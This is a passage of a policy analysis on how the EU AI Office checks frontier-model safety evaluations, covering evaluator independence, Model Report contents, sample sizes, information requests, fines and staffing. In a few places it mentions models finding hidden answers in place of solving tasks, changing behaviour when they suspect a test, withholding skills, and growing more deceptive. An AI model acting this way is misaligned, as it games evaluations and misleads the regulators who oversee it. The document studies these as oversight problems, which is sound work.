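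The Code's definition protects an evaluator's freedom to reach a conclusion but does not mention the freedom to publish it. SecureBio could therefore count as independent even though it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. But requiring approval would conflict with Measure 3.5 if a provider counted the same evaluator towards its duty to give access after release.

### The AI Office's two workshops

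The definition leaves so much open that the AI Office has begun to develop its own criteria. On 12 June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought experts for a workshop on the evaluators whom providers engage, not those the Commission may appoint itself. The Commission selected 20 organisations for their experience in evaluating models or their work on AI governance, and experts from 19 of them took part on 15 July.

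The AI Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. According to its summary of the workshop report, published by the European Commission on 21 October, the response was positive, with some questions and concerns. Participants suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The views in the report are provisional, and the AI Office refers to communicating "(parts of)" the system, so providers may not see all of it.

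A scoring system suits independence better than a simple yes or no, because fees and business ties vary in degree. But if the scores are added together, a laboratory owned by the provider's main investor could make up for poor independence with high marks for expertise, although the Code requires both. A minimum score on each criterion would prevent this. The summary also says evaluators should be free from the provider's financial "influence", a stricter word than the Code's "dependence". If the AI Office means it literally, almost any paid evaluator could fail.

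On 27 November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals for a second workshop, on embedded evaluations, to be held online in January 2027. It defines these as assessments in which qualified outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office asks how to judge evaluators whose best work is confidential, and whether a regulator should grade them. It also asks who should settle disputes about scope, when a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether evaluators need cooling-off periods or rotation.

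The call describes the workshop as an exchange on the "state of the art" in embedded evaluation. The phrase could have legal consequences because Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art. If the AI Office came to regard embedding as the state of the art for loss of control, a signatory that offered only a few weeks of access to a finished model would have to explain why that was enough. The AI Office has not taken this position.

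### Too few evaluators, and the search exit

The market for outside evaluation is small. CNBC describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, and quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian as saying they lack a viable business model. If the Code applied to 5 to 15 providers, as its drafters assumed, and each needed an outside evaluation for each of four specified risks, a single round of new models would require 20 to 60 evaluations. One organisation could do several, but the same ones keep appearing, and METR is now working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

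Embedding makes the shortage worse in the short run. If every provider hosted one team the size of Apollo's, those teams alone would need 30 to 90 experienced people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

The search exemption therefore has a purpose. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, recommended outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. It argued that this would allow for an immature market while giving new evaluators enough certainty to enter it. The final Code adopted a similar search period but looser wording, which exempts a provider that fails to "appoint" an evaluator. A provider could find qualified organisations,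 offer each a contract that forbids publication, and, if they all refused, report that it had appointed nobody.

The largest companies will struggle to argue that they cannot find outside evaluators. Anthropic had METR working inside the company about a month after its pledge, and OpenAI had signed four organisations after about two months. They already had relationships with several of these evaluators. A smaller provider may lack such relationships, and the exemption for providers that cannot find evaluators may be its only honest option, particularly if the best-known ones are busy.

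A strict standard of independence would also lead more providers to claim the exemption for those that cannot find a qualified evaluator. If the AI Office disqualified every evaluator that accepts a fee, providers would have to rely on government institutes and charities, which choose their own priorities. The AI Office would do better to allow payment within limits and insist that evaluators control their methods and conclusions. When a provider claims the exemption, the AI Office can ask for the public call, the list of organisations the provider contacted, the terms it offered and its reasons for rejecting applicants. It can also ask the organisations that declined for their reasons. If they declined because of the access or publication terms, the provider should not get the exemption.

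## What the Model Report shows the AI Office

The AI Office judges evaluations mainly from documents because it does not watch them happen. The most important document is the Safety and Security Model Report, which signatories must write for each model under Commitment 7 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A signatory may cover several models in one report if readers could not understand one model's assessment without the others. Signatories may also refer to earlier reports instead of repeating them, so a supervisor may need several documents to follow one assessment. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

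### The evidence required by Measure 7.3

Measure 7.3 lists what a signatory must report about its risk assessment. The table covers the items that bear on the quality of evaluations.

| Required content | What a supervisor can check | What the Code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All results relevant to understanding the systemic risks | Whether unfavourable results appear next to reassuring ones | The provider judges which results are relevant |
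| The tests and tasks, and how the provider ran and scored them | The number of runs and the treatment of refusals or cheating | No figure is compulsory, not even the sample size |
| How the provider elicited the model | Tools, attempts and token budgets | The level of detail |
| Comparisons with human baselines, across model versions and across test settings | Whether the result depends on one version or set-up | Baselines are due only "where applicable" |
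| At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | Whether the model's answers fit the description | Samples need not be full trajectories |
| Access and resources given to internal and external evaluators | Whether the team had enough time and the right model version | The provider describes the access but need not attach the logs |

The Model Report must include all relevant evaluation results. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. If a provider got two such different results in a test of cyber skills, it would have to report both. It could still leave out an abandoned pilot test by deciding it was irrelevant, and the AI Office would have no way to notice.

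The usefulness of a human baseline depends on how well the report describes the people in it. A model that outscores biology students may still score lower than a trained virologist. If the risk is that novices could make a weapon, the relevant comparison is with novices who don't have the model. A supervisor should therefore look for the baseline group's size, training, tools and time limit.

The provider must also compare the model's systemic risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when fully elicited. If the difference is large, the case for release depends on the safeguards, and the provider must have tested them thoroughly under Appendix 3.3. The report must also outline how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months. If the provider plans to add tools or further training, a supervisor can ask whether the safety margin allows for them.

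### Reports from outside evaluators

Measure 7.4 requires signatories to include any available reports from independent external evaluators. A signatory that used such an evaluator must explain its choice by reference to the required qualifications, and one that did not must show that an exception in Appendix 3.5 applied. Measure 7.2 also requires an account of whether and how the evaluators' input affected the decision to release the model.

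The word "available" weakens this requirement, because the Code does not oblige an evaluator to write a report. The provider also has to respect existing confidentiality obligations and the evaluators' control over publication. A contract that makes the findings confidential could therefore keep an evaluator's own report from the AI Office. The provider would still find it hard to omit the scores, since Measure 7.3 covers all relevant results and does not distinguish between internal and external tests.

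The provider may either describe the access it gave the evaluators or arrange for them to send that information directly to the AI Office when it submits its Model Report. The second option is better for the AI Office, which would learn from the evaluators themselves if their access had been too short or too limited.

### When the report arrives

Measure 7.7 requires signatories to give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. They may redact only what national security laws require them to. They must share any updated report within five business days of confirming the update.

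A signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the signatory files an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify accepting the risk, state the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would fail, and explain how the signatory decided to proceed. It must also describe any material changes to the wider risk landscape, such as new training techniques. It need not include any of the evaluation evidence in Measure 7.3, so the AI Office may have the signatory's conclusion without the supporting test results for up to three weeks after release.

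The AI Office sees a provider's criteria before a model's release, but the Code does not give it time to review the evidence by then. Signatories must confirm their Safety and Security Framework at least two weeks before release and share it within five business days of confirming it, so the Office receives a new Framework at least a week before the model is released. The Office can use that week to study the risk tiers and decide which results would matter most.

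Models released before 2 August 2025 may have no Model Report yet. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### What five samples can reveal

If 5% of the trajectories in a test contain a fault, such as a software bug or a refusal scored as a wrong answer, a random sample of five has only a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) of including at least one faulty trajectory.

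| Share of trajectories with the fault | Chance that five samples show at least one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 50% | 97% | 5 |

Five samples will usually reveal a badly broken test, but more often than not they will miss a fault that affects 5% or 10% of runs. If all five look fine, the fault rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. If one of the five contains a refusal, the exact 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%. The AI Office therefore cannot correct the score from such a sample, but it has good reason to ask for more samples.

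The calculation assumes a test with many runs. If a provider ran a simulated network attack ten times, five samples would cover half the runs. If three of the ten runs were faulty, the samples would include at least one faulty run 92% of the time.

A reader can also combine samples from different tests. A report on 20 evaluations would contain at least 100 samples. If a fault in the provider's software caused 5% of runs to time out in every test, 100 samples would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one timeout. A reader looking at each test separately could dismiss a single timeout as an accident.

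The required random sampling helps prevent a provider from choosing its best examples, but it is an inefficient way to find scoring errors. At the fault rate OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, about 16%, five random tasks would include at least one faulty task 59% of the time. Five tasks drawn from those that OpenAI's model often failed would include one about 99% of the time. A supervisor who suspects that a test understates a model's ability should therefore also ask for a random sample of failures.

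The provider draws the samples itself, and the Code does not require it to prove that it drew them at random. The AI Office could ask for a numbered list of all runs with their scores and then choose which runs to see. It could also use the list to check whether the average score in the report matches the individual scores.

### Asking for more, and reading whole trajectories

Measure 7.3 gives the AI Office a right to ask for "a sufficiently large number" of further random samples from a relevant evaluation, but the Code does not define that number. The AI Office could use the table above to choose one. It would decide how common a fault would have to be to change its view of the result, then ask for enough samples to detect a fault that common. To detect a fault that occurs in 5% of runs, for example, it could ask for 59 samples.

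The AI Office should also specify what kind of samples it wants. The Code's examples of samples are "completions, generations, and/or trajectories", so a provider could send only the model's final answers, even for a task with hundreds of steps. A signatory must send particular trajectories if they materially inform the understanding of a risk, but it can only send those it has noticed.

A final answer can show that the model refused or gave a wrong result. Several other faults are visible only in the full trajectory:

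- The model failed before it reached the part of the task that tests the relevant skill, as when Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network of a range built to test attacks on industrial systems.
- The model found the hidden answer instead of solving the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.
- A tool stopped working halfway through, and the model spent the rest of its budget trying to repair it.
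- The model remarked that it was probably in a test, and then changed its approach.

Even complete trajectories may not be enough, because a scoring error like those in SWE-bench Verified makes a correct solution look like an ordinary failure. To find such an error, a supervisor also needs the scoring code.

The AI Office can request evaluation records much faster than it can read them. One run of AISI's simulated attack can use up to 100 million tokens. Much of this is earlier text that the model processes again at each step. Even if only 1% were new, that would be roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that rate, 59 trajectories would take about 2,950 hours. The AI Office would therefore have to search the records with software, probably including other models, and have people read the suspicious passages.

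### What stays with the provider, and what the public sees

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep other information and supply it on request. They must maintain detailed descriptions of:

- the model's architecture
- its integration into AI systems
- the evaluations, including their results and strategies
- the safety mitigations

Providers must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the main decisions in their risk assessment and why they chose particular methods. The ten-year rule comes before this second duty in the text, and the Code sets no separate period for it. A provider could therefore keep the records of why it stopped testing for less time than the description of the test.

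Signatories must also keep the descriptions "up-to-date", so later checks may rely on a description that differs from the one that applied when the company released the model. Model Report updates need a version number and a list of changes, but Measure 10.1 does not require these for the underlying documents. The AI Office could ask for dated versions.

The public receives much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must contain high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The measure does not require them to publish samples, scoring rules or elicitation methods. Only the AI Office can compare a summary with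 the full report, so outside researchers cannot tell whether the summary is more reassuring.

### OpenAI's public summary, item by item

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code and its framework under California's frontier AI law. It describes how OpenAI assesses and reports on its models in general. The table compares its contents with the main items the Code requires in a Model Report or a Framework.

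| Item | Stated | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results and scoring | Proxy tests, with performance levels set in advance | The tests, the levels and the scores |
| Elicitation | A one-time elicitation gives a lower bound on ability | Techniques, token budgets and attempts |
| Human baselines | Tier descriptions that refer to novices and experts | Measured comparisons |
| Random samples | Nothing | Samples, and how OpenAI selects them |
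| Outside evaluators | Independent third parties may take part | Their names, access and qualifications |
| Risk tiers | Three each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control | Tiers for manipulation, and the tier each model has reached |
| Safeguards for each tier | A general list | Which safeguards each tier requires |
| Forecasts of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached | Nothing | Dates or probabilities |
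| Responsibility for risk | The responsible companies, boards and advisory group | How responsibility passes down to operational teams |

The first five omissions are not faults in this document, because evaluation results belong in a Model Report and OpenAI says it publishes details of its assessments in system cards. System cards can be more specific; for example, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 states the token budget for at least one test. The unredacted Framework and Model Reports that the AI Office receives may also contain every item in the right-hand column.

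The passages where OpenAI's stated policy differs from the Code are more important. OpenAI says it "may" obtain input from independent evaluators, while Appendix 3.5 requires external evaluation unless an exception applies. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and will consider an update unnecessary if their capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code allows this exception only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, and does not include the word "materially". If a model became more inclined to deceive without becoming more capable, OpenAI could therefore consider an update unnecessary when the Code does not allow the exception.

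The largest difference concerns harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three. It considers many manipulation risks better addressed by measures such as monitoring after release than by evaluations before it. This may be scientifically reasonable, because influence operations depend on how people use a model at scale. But Measure 3.2 requires evaluations for each identified risk, and Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers for all four. The AI Office should look for both in OpenAI's unredacted documents.

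OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound. It says that it also considers expert red-teaming and third-party tests, and that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. For each tier that OpenAI believes a model has not reached, a supervisor should therefore be able to find the additional evidence for that conclusion in the Model Report.

### Evaluation Cards and other reporting formats

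The Code does not prescribe a format for evaluation results, so two providers can describe the same kind of test in ways that are hard to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a common record of what a benchmark measures, how the evaluator ran it, and which model they tested. Reuel was a vice-chair of one of the working groups that drafted the Code.

The researchers based the format on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Each score in a card has a path that identifies the family of benchmarks, any composite index, the benchmark, the subset of questions and the metric. Their example is a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The path shows that the figure measures accuracy on the advanced mathematics part of a version called MATH-500. A reader who saw only "MATH" could compare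 the figure with a score on different questions.

The cards also show four signals: whether settings needed for a re-run are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether other results are comparable. Reuel and colleagues applied them to about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed for a re-run was missing in 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same thing, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developers 0.0%.

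Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These figures cover public reporting, mostly outside the Code, rather than what signatories send to the AI Office. But they suggest that developers will not supply the necessary settings unless someone specifically asks for them.

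The main gain for Model Reports would be that missing facts would show up as empty fields. In a long narrative, a supervisor can easily overlook that the provider never stated its token limit. Earlier formats help less with this because, in the paper's comparison, Audit Cards, Eval Factsheets and STREAM each cover part of the documentation but don't structure the data from individual runs. Evaluation Cards take this data from Every Eval Ever, a format into which results from several common test programs, including AISI's Inspect, can be converted.

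The format would not cover everything a supervisor needs. It leaves out most decisions made before and during a test, such as commitments about the analysis, pilot runs and midway changes, because authors rarely publish them. The researchers suggest recording these separately, for instance through preregistration. They also accept partly completed cards, which encourages voluntary use but would be too lenient for a regulator. Much of the format suits benchmarks better than laboratory trials or simulated attacks with human defenders. The AI Office could make a short set of fields compulsory and add some for the Code's concerns, such as the misuse actor that the elicitation had to match.

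### What signatories say about their adherence

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, describes how the company says its work supports the Code. It cites testing before release, system cards, a network of outside testers, cooperation with the British and American AI institutes, and the company's two risk frameworks. It contains no evaluation results, so readers cannot tell from it whether any test met Appendix 3.

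When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it acknowledged that the industry was still developing best practices for assessing these risks and that different risks need different methods. If practice is still unsettled, a provider's statement in a Model Report that it followed industry practice is a weak defence of its method. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) announces Google's support for a separate code on AI-generated content and mentions in passing that Google signed the general-purpose Code in 2025.

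*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares such public documents with the Code more systematically. The researchers collected passages from the safety frameworks and model cards of more than a dozen companies and matched them to measures in a draft of the Code. They say the comparison does not indicate legal compliance. A matching passage shows that a company has described a practice, but not how well it carried out the practice on a particular model.

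### A reader's view or the provider's account

CSET expected the safety chapter as a whole to set a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice. The evidence supports this for reporting. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found nothing about elicitation in the public documents of five of the eight developers it examined. A signatory now has to describe its elicitation to the AI Office for every relevant test. A specialist who receives the token budgets, scoring rules and access periods can identify many weak evaluations without running any tests.

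Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access to technical findings is not enough. Providers also decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and she says nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating what providers choose.

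Her claim is too strong for signatories of the Code. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for accepting the risk, and the Framework must justify the risk tiers. But she is right about many of the smaller choices. For example, a Model Report should show that a provider stopped its cyber tests at ten million tokens, but the reason may appear only in records the provider compiles when the AI Office asks. These choices can determine the result, as the token limit did in AISI's tests.

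The report is therefore good evidence of how the provider says it tested, but much weaker evidence that the report is complete. The parts that depend least on the provider's selection deserve the most weight: reports by outside evaluators, information that those evaluators send directly, and samples that the AI Office chooses from a complete list of runs. A taxonomy could add the reasons for stopping a test to every report from the start, but this would help only if providers had to support their answers. A provider could write "Further testing was unlikely to change the result", and a supervisor would still need the curve of scores against token budget to know whether that was true.

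## What the AI Office can do beyond reading the report

A Model Report may not show whether a low score would stay low with a larger token budget, or whether the provider left out a test that went badly. To find out, the AI Office can talk to the provider, demand documents or test the model itself. The Commission can also require changes and impose fines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedures for evaluations and fines. It took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers themselves.

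### Compliance dialogues and the Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office has held technical compliance dialogues with providers since 2025. On its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls them "a first tool of choice" and promises that they will continue, or even intensify, alongside the formal enforcement powers. The AI Office may use those powers when dialogue is not enough.

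A dialogue needs no legal trigger and can reveal reasons that a report omits. An engineer can explain in minutes why the team stopped a cyber test at ten million tokens, and a follow-up question may reveal a pilot test missing from the report. The main limit is that the provider decides how much to share. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an AI Office official found some smaller providers forthcoming but larger ones hesitant to share information. The official spoke in March, before the enforcement powers began, and the larger providers may have become more open since.

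A misleading answer in an informal conversation also carries less legal risk. The AI Act links its fines for incorrect information to formal requests, so those fines probably would not apply here. If an answer matters to its judgement, the AI Office can ask the same question in a formal request.

The AI Office also holds this dialogue with signatories as a group, through the Signatory Taskforce. At the July 2026 meeting, it explained that usage data can feed into the risk assessment, which affects how a provider must treat its earlier tests. If a test suggested that novices gain little from a model, but usage records show novices completing difficult laboratory procedures with its help, the provider has to reconcile the two. The AI Office also restricted the use of "marginal risk" clauses at that meeting, but it did not present a final method for judging whether a rival's model is less safe.

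These interpretations are useful because every signatory hears the same one. But they are not legally binding, and the companies taking part have an interest in lenient readings.

### Requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and "any additional information" necessary to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its work.

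The AI Office can easily meet the condition for requesting information from a provider, and for most doubts about a test this is its most useful power. It can ask for the scoring code, the results of every run, dated planning notes and the contract with an outside evaluator. With these it could recalculate a score or discover that the provider chose its main outcome measure after seeing the data.

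But a request can only obtain information that somebody recorded. If nobody tried a second scaffold, no document shows what the model would have done with one. The power covers information, and the Commission probably could not use it to make a provider run a new test.

### The first requests, in August 2026

The Commission sent its first requests for information in the week of 24 August 2026. On Wednesday 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it had used its new powers for the first time that week. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to Monday 24 August. He was well placed to know, as a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose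 models. Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because the interview appeared three days earlier. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests that weekend.

Accounts also differ on which requests went to more than 30 companies. Euractiv and Mondaq link that figure to the questions about copyright and training data, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, used it for all the requests together. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes him as saying that they went to more than 30 companies "in two main areas", which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) identifies as model safety and security, and copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also attributes the combined figure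 to a spokesman and places the companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

The Commission has not published how many companies received the safety questions, and it withheld their names. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included some developers of the most advanced models. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some.

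The safety questions covered three subjects, according to Virkkunen's account.

- **Security.** The Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models, digitally and physically, against theft by people or by AI.
- **External evaluation.** It asked how much access companies give to outside evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside.
- **Monitoring.** It asked how companies monitor the use of a model after release.

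The question about access is directly relevant to Appendices 3.4 and 3.5, and it is a sensible place to start because it can be answered from access logs and contracts. The public accounts give no indication that the Commission asked about sample sizes, token budgets or scoring rules, although it may have discussed these with some companies in the dialogues.

Regnier described the letters as simple requests for information and said that dialogue with all the companies was continuing. No formal proceedings or fines seem to have been made public by early December 2026. Euractiv reports that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The wording of the Act, however, requires a provider to answer the first request.

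### The AI Office's own evaluation

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds. The first is to check compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, so the AI Office normally has to ask for documents before it tests. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, which gives the AI Office a reason to test that does not depend on what the provider has reported.

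An evaluation can show what documents don't, especially whether different elicitation would have raised the score. How much it shows depends on the evaluators' access. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission must specify the access it wants and the deadline, and the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can request up to the same access as the provider's own employees have.

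| Access that the Commission may require | What it adds to a check of the provider's test |
|---|---|
| Programming interface | New runs with other prompts, more attempts or larger token budgets |
| Model weights (the model's parameters) | Further training to remove refusals or bring out a skill that the model withholds |
| Inspecting and changing the system state during use | A check on whether the software discards the model's memory or earlier reasoning |
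| Source code | A search for limits and errors in the software around the model |
| Hosting infrastructure | Confirmation of the version and settings in use |

Other provisions address practical problems that can spoil a test. The Commission may set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which keeps long runs from failing because of a slow connection. The provider must remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging, so that the provider can't see the AI Office's questions.

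To repeat a provider's test, the AI Office would need the tasks, the scaffold and the scoring code as well as access to the model. It would use Article 91 to request these test materials. If the provider has deleted the version of the model it tested, the Office cannot recover it through either model access or Article 91.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can choose them through a public call, from a standing list based on such a call, or through procurement, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The independence rules for these experts are stricter than the Code's in one respect. The Commission must consider an expert's contracts with the provider under investigation "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months, whereas the Code's definition concerns dependence on the provider whose model the evaluator tests.

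This could be awkward for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that now work inside the leading companies. The Commission must take such contracts into account, but they do not automatically exclude an expert. A provider could still cite them in the "reasoned observations" it may submit about an appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if those observations "manifestly and unequivocally" show that the expert does not meet the criteria, which is a hard test to pass. A standing list of experts would let the Commission examine their independence before it urgently needs one.

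### Required measures and a gap in the wording

Article 93 allows the European Commission to require a provider to take three kinds of measure, which are listed on its *Article 93* page.

| Measure | Stated condition, besides being necessary and appropriate |
|---|---|
| Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
| Measures to mitigate a systemic risk | The AI Office's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" |
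| Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | None |

The Commission could order a provider to document a test properly, because Article 53 covers technical documentation, including the results of the model's evaluation. On this wording, it could not use the same power to order a better test, because the compliance measures do not mention Article 55, which contains the evaluation duty. The Commission might argue that re-testing is part of mitigating a risk, but it would first need an evaluation of its own. If it lacked the staff to evaluate models, it would therefore also lose much of its power to require safeguards.

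The Commission has two ways around the gap. If a provider offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. A provider that wants to avoid a fine might offer outside tests with a larger token budget. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission take interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. These measures require an urgent risk of serious damage and a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence suggests an infringement at first sight. Releasing a model with no credible test of its ability to help make biological weapons might meet these conditions, but a dispute over the width of a confidence interval would not.

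### Fines

A poor evaluation can lead directly to a fine. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a required measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, so the EUR 15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below EUR 500 million. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, estimates that 3% would exceed EUR 9 billion for Alphabet. He gives a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets a single ceiling for all these cases.

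The investigation that precedes a fine can reveal information about a test. After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. A provider defending its elicitation would have good reason to attach records it had not volunteered before.

The Commission must act within five years of the infringement or, if the infringement continued, within five years of its end. The period restarts each time the Commission requests information, requests access or invites the provider to a structured dialogue, normally up to a maximum of ten years. The Code's requirement to keep descriptions of evaluations for ten years roughly matches this maximum.

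A fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so one badly designed test is unlikely to cost a company 3% of its turnover. Politics may also hold the Commission back, since many of the leading providers are American. Soares (2026) writes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a EUR 890 million fine for Google under another law.

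### Staff, experts and an illustrative workload

The AI Office employed more than 140 people in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Those backgrounds are better suited to testing models for cyber offence than for biological weapons risk. The AI Office also has other work, such as supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own model.

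The AI Office can draw on outside help. Its scientific panel has 60 independent experts and held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, whose tasks include supporting model testing and evaluation. The Commission has also put out a tender for technical assistance on AI safety, with one lot for evaluating AI agents. These arrangements add expertise, but a panel of advisers with other jobs cannot replace full-time engineers who run tests.

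Christoph considers the AI Office significantly under-resourced. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the current safety unit, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* indicates that the Commission is already hiring.

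Repeating every provider's evaluations would take roughly 11 team-years of work a year. If ten providers each release three models a year, and each model needs one evaluation for each of the Code's four specified risks, there are 10 × 3 × 4 = 120 evaluations to repeat. At 20 business days each, the period the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations, the total is 2,400 team-days, and the estimate counts 220 working days in a team-year. The table varies the number of providers within the 5 to 15 that the drafters assumed, and assumes five people per team.

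| Providers | Models per provider a year | Evaluations a year | Team-years | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 40 | 3.6 | 18 |
| 10 | 3 | 120 | 10.9 | 55 |
| 15 | 4 | 240 | 21.8 | 109 |

In the middle case, the AI Office would need more people for re-runs alone than its safety unit had in total. All these inputs are assumptions. Re-running a finished test with the provider's software could take much less than 20 days, but a laboratory trial with novices would take far longer. Providers usually run several tests for each risk, but the table includes only one.

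Computing costs are a smaller problem. At AISI's average of about $10 per run, 120 evaluations a year, each with 100 cyber tasks run ten times, would cost $1.2 million.

Selective checks are therefore more realistic. Re-running one test per provider each year would take 200 team-days, slightly less than a year's work for one team. The best tests to re-run are those whose result decided whether the provider could release the model, particularly if the score was just below a risk tier or was still rising when the test stopped.

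Some checks should be random, so that providers cannot predict which tests the AI Office will repeat. But random checks alone can easily miss flawed evaluations. If the AI Office repeated 12 of the 120 evaluations at random, it would have a 10% chance of catching a single badly flawed one. If three were flawed, its chance of picking at least one would still be only about 27%. The AI Office would do better to use the logs and samples it receives to decide where to look.

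### Is dialogue with spot checks enough?

The Commission favours dialogue backed by formal powers. Providers know their models best, testing methods change quickly, and companies may admit mistakes sooner if they expect a fair hearing rather than a fine. Dialogue also suits a small staff, because one conversation can resolve a question that would otherwise take weeks of testing.

Experience with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, offers some support. Christoph recounts that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law taking effect for the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he argues that the platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission asking for information. The comparison is imperfect because outsiders can see much of what a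 platform does, such as its advertisements and page design, whereas almost nobody outside the company can see how a developer tested its model for biological weapons risk.

Others want the Commission to use its powers soon. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society organisations asked its leaders in a letter to act "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years and that regulators should not wait for a major incident. Christoph warns that the framework could produce paperwork without useful safety information.

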